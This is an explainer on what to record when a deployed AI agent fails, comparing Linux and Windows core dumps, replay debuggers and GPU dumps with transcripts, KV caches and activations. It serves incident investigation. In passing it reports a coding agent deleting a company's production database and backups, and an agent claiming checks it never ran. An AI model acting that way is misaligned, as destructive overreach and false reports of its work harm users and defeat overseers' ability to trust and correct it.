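# Core dumps for AI: what to record when a deployed model fails

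## What a core dump and a running language model are

When a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, the operating system stops it and can save a file called a core dump. The file contains a copy of the program's memory at the moment of failure, along with the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values in use. To find the fault, engineers open the file in a debugger, a tool for examining programs, and see which function was running and what data it was working on. The name comes from magnetic core memory, the main storage technology of early computers, according to IEEE's *Core dumps*.

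An AI agent can do serious damage without any such fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Suppose a folder holds two files: report.txt, which is current, and report_v2.txt, a draft abandoned last year. A user asks an agent to delete the old report, and the agent deletes report.txt. The command was valid and the agent had permission to run it. The server running the model reports a successful request, the user's machine reports a successful deletion, and the agent tells the user that the old report is gone. There is no core dump to examine, because Linux produces one when certain signals terminate a program (*core(5)*, Linux man-pages, 2026), and no program terminated here.

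Real cases follow the same pattern on a larger scale. According to a software company's founder, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call in April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*).

Many of the failures that users report are silent. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) identifies 255 bugs, drawn from the public bug reports of four agent projects, that appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of response. Of these, 108 were silent errors, in which the agent seemed to run normally but the result was wrong. Another 71 were crashes, and the rest were visible error messages, endless retries or hangs. The split varied widely by project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 56 silent errors and 2 crashes, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had 5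 silent errors and 37 crashes. Users can only report failures they notice, so the true share of silent ones is probably higher.

Ordinary monitoring is not much help with silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a study of the software that routes requests to model providers, separates loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones, which return the web's standard success code and pass every health check. In one case, two processes updated the same conversation at once, and the later one overwrote what the other had added. Parts of the conversation vanished from the model's input, but every request counted as a success. Pandey and Singh consider silent failures the most severe, though their catalog has only five entries, two of them silent.

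### How a deployed model works

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers that training produces, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The weights define the version of the model. Ordinary use does not change them, so a model that has just requested the wrong deletion has the same weights as before the request.

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Its context is the exact sequence of tokens from which it produces the next one. An agent's context contains much more than the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex places a request such as "Delete the old report" after general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the current working directory.

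The model computes activations, which are temporary internal numbers, layer by layer for every token in the context. The server discards most of them almost immediately, but it stores those called keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for each new token. In each layer, the calculation for a new token uses a key and a value for every earlier token. The key helps determine how much the earlier token counts, and the value is what that token contributes. The cache adds no information, because a server can recompute it from the same weights and tokens, apart from small rounding differences.

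The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is usually

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. The names of the two reports diverge after "report", so the deletion may come down to a single token. Say the token that leads to report.txt scores 2, the one that leads to report_v2.txt scores 1, and no other token is a serious candidate. Then the wrong file goes in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1, and in 88% at 0.5. The token that comes out of the draw joins the context, and the calculation starts again for the next one.

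A second run may therefore end differently. Developers can fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee an exact repeat, whether the model runs locally or on a remote service.

The model only outputs tokens, so the deletion is carried out by the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is the model's request for an action outside itself, such as running a command or querying a service. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before the final message. Many models also write a chain of thought,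 which is reasoning text that precedes an answer or an action, and Codex includes it in the next request.

The model retains nothing between requests. Codex sends the history again every time, so its apparent memory is a growing context. An ordinary program's memory, by contrast, changes as the program runs and disappears when it ends unless something saves a copy.

The history is not always complete, though. A model can take only so many tokens at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the shorter version left out edits the agent had already made, and the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. Users also can't read the full chain of thought, because Codex receives it in encrypted form with a readable summary, and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it.

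### Four kinds of record

People use "log" loosely for almost anything a system writes down, but it matters to someone investigating the lost report whether the surviving record is a log in the strict sense, a snapshot, a transcript or a replayable recording.

A log is a running list of events that someone decided in advance to record. Here it might contain one relevant line giving the time, the user's account, the command to remove report.txt, and a success code. That line shows which file was deleted and when, but doesn't show why, and the log includes the context only if a developer chose to record it. Because the harness writes the log, not the model, the log can be used to check the model's account of what it did. In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, an agent's message listed checks it had supposedly carried out, including opening a browser's developer tools, but the harness had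 no record of any such calls.

A snapshot is a copy of all or part of a system's state at one moment. A core dump is a snapshot taken when a program crashes, although Linux engineers can also take one from a program that is still running. For agents, *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) proposes saving the internal state before each decision. A snapshot of the context and folder from just before the deletion would contain both reports and the exact text from which the model produced its command. A snapshot from a second later would contain only one report. Neither snapshot would show how the agent reached that point, except through any history in the context, which compaction may have removed.

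A transcript is the recorded sequence of inputs, chain of thought, tool calls, results and outputs of one run. In the example, it might consist of the request, a listing of the folder, a line of reasoning that the file without a version number must be the older one, the command, an empty result and the closing message. The transcript shows the mistake in the reasoning, before the deletion. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the general point that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. An investigator with only the log might conclude from the command that the agent had mistyped a name.

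*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record a trajectory and treats it as the agent's counterpart to the execution state that engineers inspect when they debug a program. The comparison is partly right. The model carries nothing over between requests except its context, so a full transcript lets an investigator rebuild nearly everything the model had to go on. But a core dump also includes data that nobody chose to record, while a transcript has only the text that passed in and out. It lacks the activations, and it lacks the two files' modification dates if the agent never asked for them. The line about version numbers may not give the real cause of the deletion either, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions.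 And one transcript covers only one run, so it can't show whether the model would delete the wrong file nearly every time or once in a hundred.

A replayable recording stores enough for software to go through the run again. The idea comes from ordinary debugging. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) aimed to record program executions with low overhead. The project that maintains the debugger rr describes the purpose as recording until a failure turns up, then replaying the failure until someone fully understands it.

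*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) applies this to agents. The software saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, with details such as the model version and sampling settings. A full replay returns the recorded output at each of these points, without running a model. Developers can also replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest with new code. In one of the paper's six test cases, an agent removes a production file. When the replay supplied the model's original request, a new check on deletions blocked it. The same test failed without the check.

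For the lost report, such a recording would show whether a rule like "ask before deleting the most recently edited file" would have saved it. It would not show why the model picked report.txt, because the replay returns the recorded command instead of running the model again. If the new code leads the agent to make a request it did not make before, the recording has no response to return. Unrecorded inputs to a tool, such as the time or the contents of a database, may also have changed since the recording. Chawla and Koul used simulated models in these tests, so their results show that the replay mechanism works but not how closely a real hosted model would repeat itself.

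### Three tests for a record

An incident record is everything preserved about a failure so that others can establish what happened and why. It may combine all four kinds. Any proposal for one must address whether the record is complete, whether it is useful, and whether someone can lawfully and practically keep it.

Making a core dump complete takes almost no extra effort, because the operating system copies memory without selecting what to keep. But an agent's state is spread across several places, often with different owners. The model provider has the weights and the readable chain of thought, the harness has the tool calls, and the user has the folder. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact versions of the model and system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Even a perfect transcript of the lost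 report wouldn't meet that standard if nobody recorded the model version or what was in the folder.

A complete record can still be useless if it is too hard to interpret or search. Engineers can interpret a core dump because they have debuggers and the original program, but they would need different tools for a file of raw activations. Text is easier to read, but Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Using another model to search the record has not been reliable. In the best result that Shah cites, from a 2025 benchmark, the method identified the responsible step about 14% of the time.

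Whether anyone can keep the record depends on what is in it. Prompts and tool results contain personal data, passwords and other people's documents, and storage costs money. Under some customer agreements, the provider stores nothing by default. Chawla and Koul remove secrets before writing anything to disk, which makes a recording safer to keep but may also remove the evidence. If the filter treated file names as confidential, the record of the lost report would show that the agent deleted a file, but not which one.

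## What a core dump contains and how engineers read it

Suppose an ordinary program called tidy has the job that the agent had in the lost report example. It keeps a list of the files in a folder, looks up the name that the user types, and passes the matching entry to a function that deletes the file. The user types report_old.txt, which doesn't exist, so the lookup returns a null pointer, an address of zero that programmers use to mean "nothing found". The programmer forgot to check for that, so the deletion function still tries to read the file's path. The path sits 8 bytes into every entry, so the processor tries to read address 8. Programs aren't allowed to use that address, so the processor passes control to the kernel, the central part of the operating system.

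### From the signal to the file

The kernel sends tidy a signal, a numbered notice that something has happened. This one is SIGSEGV, number 11, which indicates an invalid memory access. A program can include its own code for handling SIGSEGV, but tidy has none, so Linux takes the default action of ending the program and writing a core dump.

The Linux man page core(5) lists the conditions that determine whether a crash produces a core dump. RLIMIT_CORE caps the size of the dump, and setting it to zero usually prevents one. The kernel also writes nothing if the disk is full, if the program can't write to the directory, or if the program's own file isn't readable. The core_pattern setting is a template for the dump file's name, which can include the program's name, the time and the signal number. If core_pattern starts with a pipe symbol, the kernel passes the dump to another program instead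 of writing the file itself. On many Linux systems that program is part of systemd, the software that starts and manages services, and it compresses the dumps and stores them in one place. Administrators can limit how many crashes the kernel passes on at once. Above that limit, the kernel logs the crash but skips the dump, so some crashes in a burst may have no dump.

A third setting, coredump_filter, selects which types of memory go into the file. Its default value is 33 in hexadecimal, or 110011 in binary, and each 1 switches on one type. The default includes the stack, which holds data for the functions in progress, and the heap, which holds data the program creates as it runs. It leaves out most of what the program has loaded from files, including its own code. So a core dump already contains only part of the program's memory, which the kernel selects by type, regardless of what might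 have caused the crash.

The dump uses ELF, the same format as a Linux program, and consists of notes and memory segments. The notes are short records. Each thread, a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others, has a note that holds its signal and its registers, including the program counter, which gives the address of the instruction the thread had reached. Other notes hold the process number, the program's name, the address that caused the fault, and a list of the files loaded into memory. Each segment is a copy of a stretch of memory, labeled with its original address so that a debugger can follow pointers from one piece of data to the next as the program would have.

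Even a tiny program's core dump contains a fair amount of data. In an example in the man-pages, a user sends a quit signal from the keyboard to `sleep`, a command that only waits, and the resulting dump is 282,624 bytes.

### From the program counter to the wrong variable

The engineer opens tidy and its dump together in gdb, the standard Linux debugger, and asks for a stack trace. Slightly shortened, the result looks like this:

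```
$ gdb ./tidy core.4127
Program terminated with signal SIGSEGV, Segmentation fault.
(gdb) backtrace
#0  delete_entry (e=0x0) at tidy.c:11
#1  tidy (name="report_old.txt") at tidy.c:16
#2  main () at tidy.c:22
```

The top line comes from the program counter. gdb looks up that address and matches it to line 11 of the source code, in a function called delete_entry. The function's only input, e, is zero, which is the wrong value. The stack shows where the zero came from, because every function call leaves a return address there that identifies the calling function and line. Line 16 passed e to delete_entry after a search for report_old.txt. The engineer can then print the list of files, which is on the heap, and see that it contains report.txt and report_v2.txt but not report_old.txt. The crash happened in delete_entry, but the mistake is in its caller, which should have checked for a null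 pointer.

Engineers need the right version of the program to read a core dump. The dump contains numbers and addresses, while the names and line numbers come from debug symbols, a table that the compiler can produce when it builds the program. Without symbols, gdb would show little more than a list of addresses. Symbols from a different build could be worse, because the same address may belong to another function, and the trace could look reasonable but be wrong. Many programs carry a build ID in their headers so that a debugger can detect the mismatch.

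*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Microsoft's symbol server, which holds symbols for every release of every Microsoft program, including betas and updates. Teams are expected to add symbols for each daily build. Microsoft also changed Windows to make dumps easier to read. Its compiler had been using a shortcut that sped up function calls but made stacks harder to trace. Programmers thought the shortcut was crucial to performance, but tests found no provable benefit, and Microsoft turned it off in an update to Windows XP.

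### Smaller and larger dumps

Engineers have been saving the contents of memory after crashes since at least 1951. When a program crashed on the Whirlwind I computer, the machine displayed the contents of its memory on a screen, a camera recorded them on microfilm, and the programmer got the film the next morning. Memory has since grown enormously, and most later core dump designs are compromises over how much of it to save.

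A Windows minidump contains the registers, the stack of every thread, a list of loaded program files, a few selected areas of data, and 256 bytes of code around each program counter. It omits most of the heap. A minidump of tidy would probably show the null pointer and the calls that led to it, so the engineer would know that the lookup had failed. It would probably not include the list of files that the lookup had searched.

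When Windows itself crashes, it can save a larger file. A kernel dump includes only the memory that the kernel uses, which may be enough to find a faulty driver but doesn't show what applications were doing. A full dump includes all of the computer's memory, so it is the slowest to save and send and the most likely to contain private data.

A small dump may leave out data that engineers later need. Windows XP made minidumps by default, and if one proved insufficient, Microsoft could change the setting to collect a kernel dump next time, but the computer might never crash in the same way again. Windows Vista saved a kernel dump at the first crash, extracted a minidump from it after restarting, and sent the minidump. The kernel dump was still available if Microsoft asked for it. For an AI agent whose failure might not recur, it would also make sense to save a large record where the failure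 happened and send only a small part of it.

### Crash collection at scale

Glerum and colleagues report on ten years of Windows Error Reporting, the Microsoft service that collects these dumps from about a billion computers. When a program crashes, the computer first sends only a short label, made up mainly of the program's name and version, the faulty component's name and version, and the position of the crashing instruction. The service groups reports with the same label into a bucket, which ideally represents one bug. In more than 90% of cases, it already has enough data about that bucket and requests no more. By default it tries to collect three dumps per bucket every 30 days, although one team collected 100,000 to investigate a set of hangs.

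Programmers working on Vista had already fixed more than 100,000 bugs with tools that analyze code without running it, and the service's error reports from test versions led them to 5,000 more. Across several Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the reports, since a dump records the program's internal state and a person can describe only the symptoms. That is plausible, but the service also counts how many users each bug affects, and programmers work on the most widespread bugs first, so the counts may explain some of the difference.

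Counting also helped engineers find causes that no single dump revealed. Microsoft received many crash reports that pointed to a reputable part of Windows, and found that 96% of the affected computers were running the same third-party driver, which had been corrupting memory. In another investigation, a programmer wrote a test to identify which part of the system held a particular lock, and ran it on 10,000 dumps.

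The service often grouped reports incorrectly. According to the journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, it may have put as many as 37% of the reports from a test version of Office in the wrong bucket by splitting one bug across several buckets. For kernel crashes in 2008, it wrongly combined different bugs in up to 14% of reports.

An AI agent's failures would be harder to sort this way. In a sample of 300 million Windows error reports, the position of the crashing instruction accounted for 68% of the buckets. An agent that deletes the wrong report has no crashing instruction, and the model runs the same code for a good decision as for a bad one. Engineers would have to sort these failures by something else, such as the type of tool call or the kind of harm.

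### What the dump leaves out

A dump shows the state of one program at one moment. If another part of the program had mistakenly removed report_old.txt from tidy's list a minute earlier, the dump would contain the shortened list but wouldn't show what had shortened it. If tidy had fetched the list from a server, the dump might contain the server's reply, but not the state of the server. The dump also wouldn't contain the text of the files in the folder, because tidy never read them into memory.

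Engineers rarely rely on a dump alone. NI's *LabVIEW Core Dumps on Linux Real-Time*, a guide for users of its industrial software, recommends combining it with logs, a simplified way to reproduce the crash, and an account of what changed when the crashes started. Microsoft's programmers can use Windows Error Reporting to request log files, program settings, and dumps of other programs that a stalled program was waiting for.

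Record-and-replay debuggers supply the history that a core dump lacks. The best known for Linux is rr, which relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions on the same data give the same result. It therefore needs to save only what enters the program from outside. O'Callahan and colleagues explain that this is mainly the results of requests to the kernel, such as reading a file, and the exact points at which signals arrived. To stop threads from interfering with each other unpredictably, rr runs only one at a time and records when it switches between them. During a replay, it copies the recorded results into memory instead of reopening the original files, and the program runs through the same states as before.

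This allows an engineer to run the program backwards. In an example from the rr project, a developer working on Firefox finds that a rectangle has the wrong width, 12000. The developer sets the debugger to watch that value and run in reverse, and it stops at the line that changed the width from 11220. In tidy, the same method would lead to the line that removed report_old.txt from the list.

Recording slows programs down, and it has to be running before the failure. In O'Callahan and colleagues' tests, four of five workloads took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long as usual. The fifth, a large software build, took 7.85 times as long. Part of that slowdown comes from running on a single processor core, which made the build take 3.36 times as long even without rr. The build also starts 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived, and rr's fast method of recording requests to the kernel begins only after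 a process has made at least 80 of them. The rr project reports slowdowns as low as 1.2 times for some Firefox tests. Across the five workloads, recordings used 0.08 to 19 megabytes of storage per second after compression, not counting copies of input files, which would be about 7 gigabytes to 1.6 terabytes over a day of continuous recording.

This overhead is easy to justify on a developer's machine while hunting for a rare bug, but harder to justify for millions of users who will never see one. Glerum and colleagues point to a 30-day study of MSN Explorer, a Microsoft browser, in which less than 1% of users had any error. They conclude that monitoring every run would add a lot of overhead for each bug it found.

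rr also works only on certain processors, which now include some 64-bit ARM chips that the original design couldn't support. It blocks programs' direct access to the graphics processor (GPU), where a language model usually does most of its calculations, so it could record a harness running on an ordinary processor but not a model running on a GPU.

### Passwords and keys

A program must hold a password in memory to log in to a database, and a key to decrypt a file. If it crashes while they are in memory, the dump may include them. The kernel copies the heap and stack without interpreting the bytes, so it doesn't filter out secrets. Anyone who receives the dump can search it for the password and key.

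Windows Error Reporting has the same problem. Microsoft can remove known identifiers, such as hardware serial numbers, but it cannot reliably find personal data in a copy of the heap or stack. It therefore collects as little of the heap as possible, asks users for permission, and restricts who can use the data and for what. Most computers send only a label, which also helps. If a dump contains personal data, privacy law may limit what a company can do with it.

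By default, Linux doesn't dump certain programs that run with another user's privileges, or programs whose files the user isn't allowed to read. A developer can also keep a secret out of the dump by marking the memory that holds it with the MADV_DONTDUMP flag, but this works only if the developer knows everywhere the secret is stored. If another function copies the secret into an unmarked buffer to print an error message, the copy goes into the dump.

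Setting the size limit to zero doesn't always prevent a core dump. The kernel ignores the limit when it passes dumps to another program, as it does on systems that use systemd. It can pass the limit to that program too, but the program then has to enforce it.

Glerum and colleagues mention two methods that are more precise. Scrash lets programs exclude sensitive regions from crash reports. Another system replaces the memory dump with the conditions that trigger the error, which sends much less data, but the user's computer has to do a lot of extra work to derive those conditions.

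### Core dumps from AI chips

Language models usually run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The most common are graphics processors, or GPUs. Accelerators have their own memory and registers, so an ordinary core dump of the server program contains little information about them. Chip makers therefore provide separate dumps.

Core dumps are especially useful for NVIDIA's GPUs. The main processor gives the GPU a task and moves on without waiting for the result, so it may be several steps ahead when an error comes back. The error message then points to the wrong place. *CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025) describes how this happened in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. After developers added support for the model GLM-4.5V, vLLM failed with an error that seemed to come from the code that combines results from several GPUs. The dump showed that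 the fault was in a different function, which handles token positions. That function worked correctly only if two sizes were equal, and for this model they weren't.

A full GPU dump of a large model would be hundreds of gigabytes, because the weights and KV cache take up nearly all of the memory. You recommends leaving out the memory and keeping little more than the type of error and the position of the failing thread, which was enough to find the bug in vLLM, but advises against using even this version in production because it slows the GPU a little. GPU dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. As with tidy, finding the exact line also requires debugging information, which the standard version of vLLM omits to save space.

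Amazon's chips work in a similar way. AWS's *Quickstart* for its Neuron software has the reader write a small program that deliberately copies data from outside the permitted range. The failure produces one file with the hardware's state and another with the end of the error log. The log gives a little of the history that a plain core dump lacks.

The errors that trigger these dumps are all low-level. Those listed in NVIDIA's debugger manual include invalid addresses, illegal instructions, stacks that have run out of space, and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write themselves. In principle, an assertion could check a model's behavior, but it would have to detect a bad decision from the numbers on the chip.

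Low-level faults can still matter when a model behaves strangely. One NVIDIA option is supposed to let the program continue briefly after a dump so that it can add its own error message, but it has sometimes caused the program to ignore the error and carry on with corrupted memory. A model running in that state could produce bad output without crashing, and the GPU dump would then be useful evidence.

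Nothing went wrong on the chip when the report was lost, though. The GPU does the same kinds of multiplication whether the next token leads to report.txt or report_v2.txt, and every address it reads is valid. An engineer could still force a dump. Kaichao You does this in *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* for GPU functions that never finish, by writing to a special file while they run. If such a dump left out the memory, it would show which function was running, which would probably be the same for either file.

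A dump that included the memory would contain the weights, the KV cache and some activations, many of which an engineer could recompute later. It might also contain data from other customers' requests, since servers often process several at once. None of this memory would have debug symbols. In tidy, gdb can label a certain number as the variable e because a programmer gave it that name and the compiler recorded it. Nobody named the numbers inside the model, so a debugger could show that an activation was 0.73, but not whether it was related to file names.

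## What state a running model holds and how large it is

A server generating a response holds many kinds of data, ranging from data that will still exist months later to data that disappears before the next token.

| State | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | As long as the provider runs that version | An update, or retirement of the model |
| Adapter or steering | One request or a whole deployment | A change of settings |
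| Token sequence | The response, unless someone saves it | The end of the request |
| KV cache | The response, then perhaps minutes to days | Other requests that need the space |
| Activations | A moment within one calculation step | Results from later layers |
| Next-token scores | One token | The next token's scores |
| Sampling settings | The response | The end of the request |
| Random state | One draw | The next draw, unless someone saved the seed |
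| Batch composition | One calculation step | Requests that join or finish |

The weights are the easiest part to preserve, because the provider already has them in a file and the server only reads them. But the same weights can behave differently from one request to the next if the server uses an adapter or steering. An adapter is a small set of extra weights for a particular customer or task. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations at some layer to push the output in a certain direction. An ordinary transcript may not mention either. vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that vLLM labels stored pieces of KV cache with the identity of any adapter. An incident record needs that label too, because the same tokens give different keys and values under a different adapter.

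The token sequence doesn't always contain the whole input. If a user attaches an image, the sequence has a run of identical placeholder tokens where the image belongs, and the server fills in the content separately. If the agent that lost the report had worked from a screenshot of the folder, the tokens alone would not show which files the folder contained.

It is hard to predict how long the KV cache lasts. vLLM divides it into blocks of, say, 16 tokens. When a response ends, vLLM marks its blocks as free but leaves their contents in place, so that a later request starting with the same text can reuse them. When vLLM needs space, it evicts the least recently used blocks first. Among blocks from the same response, it evicts the last ones first, because other requests are less likely to share the later text. This is unfortunate for an investigator, since the agent's general instructions may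 stay in memory long after the block with the deletion command is gone.

Some services keep the cache for much longer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on that model, describes a service that stores the main part of the cache for at least 72 hours. A smaller part, which covers only the most recent tokens, lasts minutes.

### The random draw and the batch

Most serving software draws tokens by a method called the Gumbel-Max trick, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking that a provider ran a model correctly. The software generates a random number g_i for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest value of

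z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. Over many draws, this gives the probabilities described earlier. In the lost report example, the two file names have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9 give totals of 2.3 and 1.9, and the agent deletes report.txt. If the second random number had been 1.5, report.txt would have survived. The seed determines these numbers, so anyone with the seed and the scores can repeat the draw.

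Token sampling can also go wrong. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Activations saved just before such a character would probably have looked normal, because the fault came after the last layer. Recording the token scores along with the chosen token would have exposed the bug.

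Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the other requests can slightly change the result for any one of them. On a GPU, the size of the batch often affects the order in which numbers are added, and the order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

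The effect can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once, other customers' tokens may affect which experts a given token reaches. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though the researchers always took the highest-scoring token. A complete record of a response would therefore include the other people's requests in its batch.

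### The size of the cache and the activations

The size of an ordinary KV cache follows from the shape of the model. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula:

KV cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Heads are parallel units within a layer, each of which compares tokens in its own way. A useful example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, an old model whose dimensions appear in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 80 layers and 8 KV heads, and the head size is 128. With 2-byte numbers, each token takes 327,680 bytes:

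2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 100,000 tokens ≈ 33 GB

Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Counting a separate set for every head makes the estimated size of the KV cache eight times too large. For 128,000 tokens, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives about 336 GB with 64 sets and 42 GB with the correct 8.

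The activation usually saved is the vector, or list of numbers, that each layer passes to the next. Its length is the model's width, 8,192 here.

Activation bytes = layers × width × bytes per number × tokens

80 × 8,192 × 2 × 100,000 tokens ≈ 131 GB

The token IDs take 4 bytes each, or 0.4 MB in total. The cache is about 80,000 times that size, and the activation vectors are over 300,000 times that size.

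The 131 GB covers only some of the activations. Inside each layer, the model expands the vector to 28,672 numbers before shrinking it again, and saving the expanded version would add about 459 GB. The model also calculates how much each token counts towards every later one, separately for each head and layer. Those values would take up about 51 TB for 100,000 tokens, though servers normally process them in pieces and never hold them all at once. A proposal to "save the activations" therefore has to specify which ones.

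### Newer models

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Its activation vectors for 100,000 tokens take about 41 GB by the same formula. The main part of its KV cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 MB for the same 100,000 tokens, which is about 1/370 of the size in Llama 3 70B.

The model's published dimensions explain the figure, although the formula for an ordinary cache doesn't apply. Only four layers compute keys and values that cover the whole context. Another 34 reuse those of an earlier layer, and the first two use only the most recent 128 tokens. Three of the four layers also merge each pair of tokens into one entry, so each token adds an average of 2.5 entries across these four layers. Each entry has 512 4-bit numbers, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, plus a 68-byte key used to find relevant entries. Multiplying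 the total of 356 bytes by 2.5 gives 890 bytes per token. Every layer also has a small cache for the latest 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the context.

The 41 GB figure for activations assumes that every token goes through all 40 layers. Most prompt tokens go through only the first 20, which saves nearly half the computation needed to process the prompt. If almost all of the 100,000 tokens were in the prompt, the model would have produced only about 20 GB of these vectors. An investigator who later ran the whole prompt through all 40 layers would get many activations that played no part in the original response. The formula also counts only the single mixture that enters each layer, but the model passes four parallel vectors between layers. Saving all four would quadruple the size.

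Other models shrink the cache by replacing part of it with a state of fixed size. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168, which gives 133 GB of activation vectors for 100,000 tokens. Only 24 of the layers have a cache that grows with the context. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which takes the figure from the released configuration, each stores 512 numbers per token, or about 2.5 GB in total for 100,000 tokens. Each of the other 69 layers keeps a block of numbers of fixed size and updates it with each new token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) assumes 128 × 128 numbers for each of 96 heads, which makes the blocks about 0.2 GB in total, however long the context.

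This design saves memory but makes a late snapshot less useful. An ordinary KV cache only grows, so a copy from the end of a response still contains the keys and values for every earlier token. In a fixed-size state, each token changes the same numbers, so a copy taken after the deletion wouldn't show what they were when the model chose the file. Saving the state after every token would take about 22 terabytes for 100,000 tokens.

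Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps those 69 layers but changes the other 24. For each new token, these 24 now select up to 2,048 earlier positions and attend only to those, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The selections are another kind of temporary state, and could show whether a layer had access to a particular line of the context at a particular step.

Models have no standard cache design to plan around. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models from a September 2026 ranking and finds designs ranging from ordinary caches to several kinds of hybrid. *Minima-KV* (2026) notes that the formula for an ordinary cache applies to only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B.

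The software that runs a model can shrink the cache further. Singh describes servers that store keys and values at lower precision, and others that permanently discard the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. Discarding them could mislead an investigator. Suppose that early in a long session the agent read a note saying that report_v2.txt was abandoned, and the server later dropped that note from the cache. The transcript would still include the note, but the model could no longer look it up. The record should therefore include the server's cache settings as well as the model version.

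### Why a copy of GPU memory is a poor record

An engineer who copied one GPU's memory at the moment of the deletion would have only part of the model's state. The weights of Llama 3 70B take 140 GB, so a server whose GPUs have 80 GB of memory each has to divide the model among them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, explains that each GPU stores keys and values only for its own attention heads. With eight GPUs, each might hold one of the model's eight KV heads, and the engineer would need copies from all eight GPUs, taken at the same step.

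The cache is also scattered within each GPU. vLLM puts each new block wherever there is space and keeps a block table that lists the locations. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt of seven tokens occupies blocks 7 and 1, and the response continues in block 3. The scheduler, a separate part of the server, manages the table and sends it to the GPUs at each step. Without the table, the engineer could not tell which request the numbers in the cache came from, or in what order.

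Many of the numbers would come from other customers. Requests in the same batch have neighboring blocks, and free blocks may still contain data from finished responses. Some blocks belong to several requests, because vLLM stores a shared opening, such as a standard set of instructions, only once. The deletion request's blocks might be missing, because when memory runs short, vLLM can move a request's blocks to the main processor's memory, or drop them and recompute them later.

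Taking the copy would also disrupt the service. vLLM (2025) describes a setting that stops the GPU as soon as a low-level fault occurs and leaves its memory intact for a debugger. Stopping the GPU would stop every other request running on it.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears, following a practice from computer forensics. GPU memory comes first and the context second, while weights and training data are near the end. The paper advises investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach, but describes recovering GPU memory as "largely aspirational" unless someone has installed tools for it beforehand. The ranking is useful for predicting what will vanish, but it is a poor guide to what is worth the most effort, because the context may take less than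 half a megabyte and may be enough to recompute much of what was in GPU memory.

### Saving part of the state

A provider that wants to record more than text can save a selection of the model's internal state. The table gives sizes for 100,000 tokens in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B.

| Selection | Size | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 0.4 MB | The text the model received and produced |
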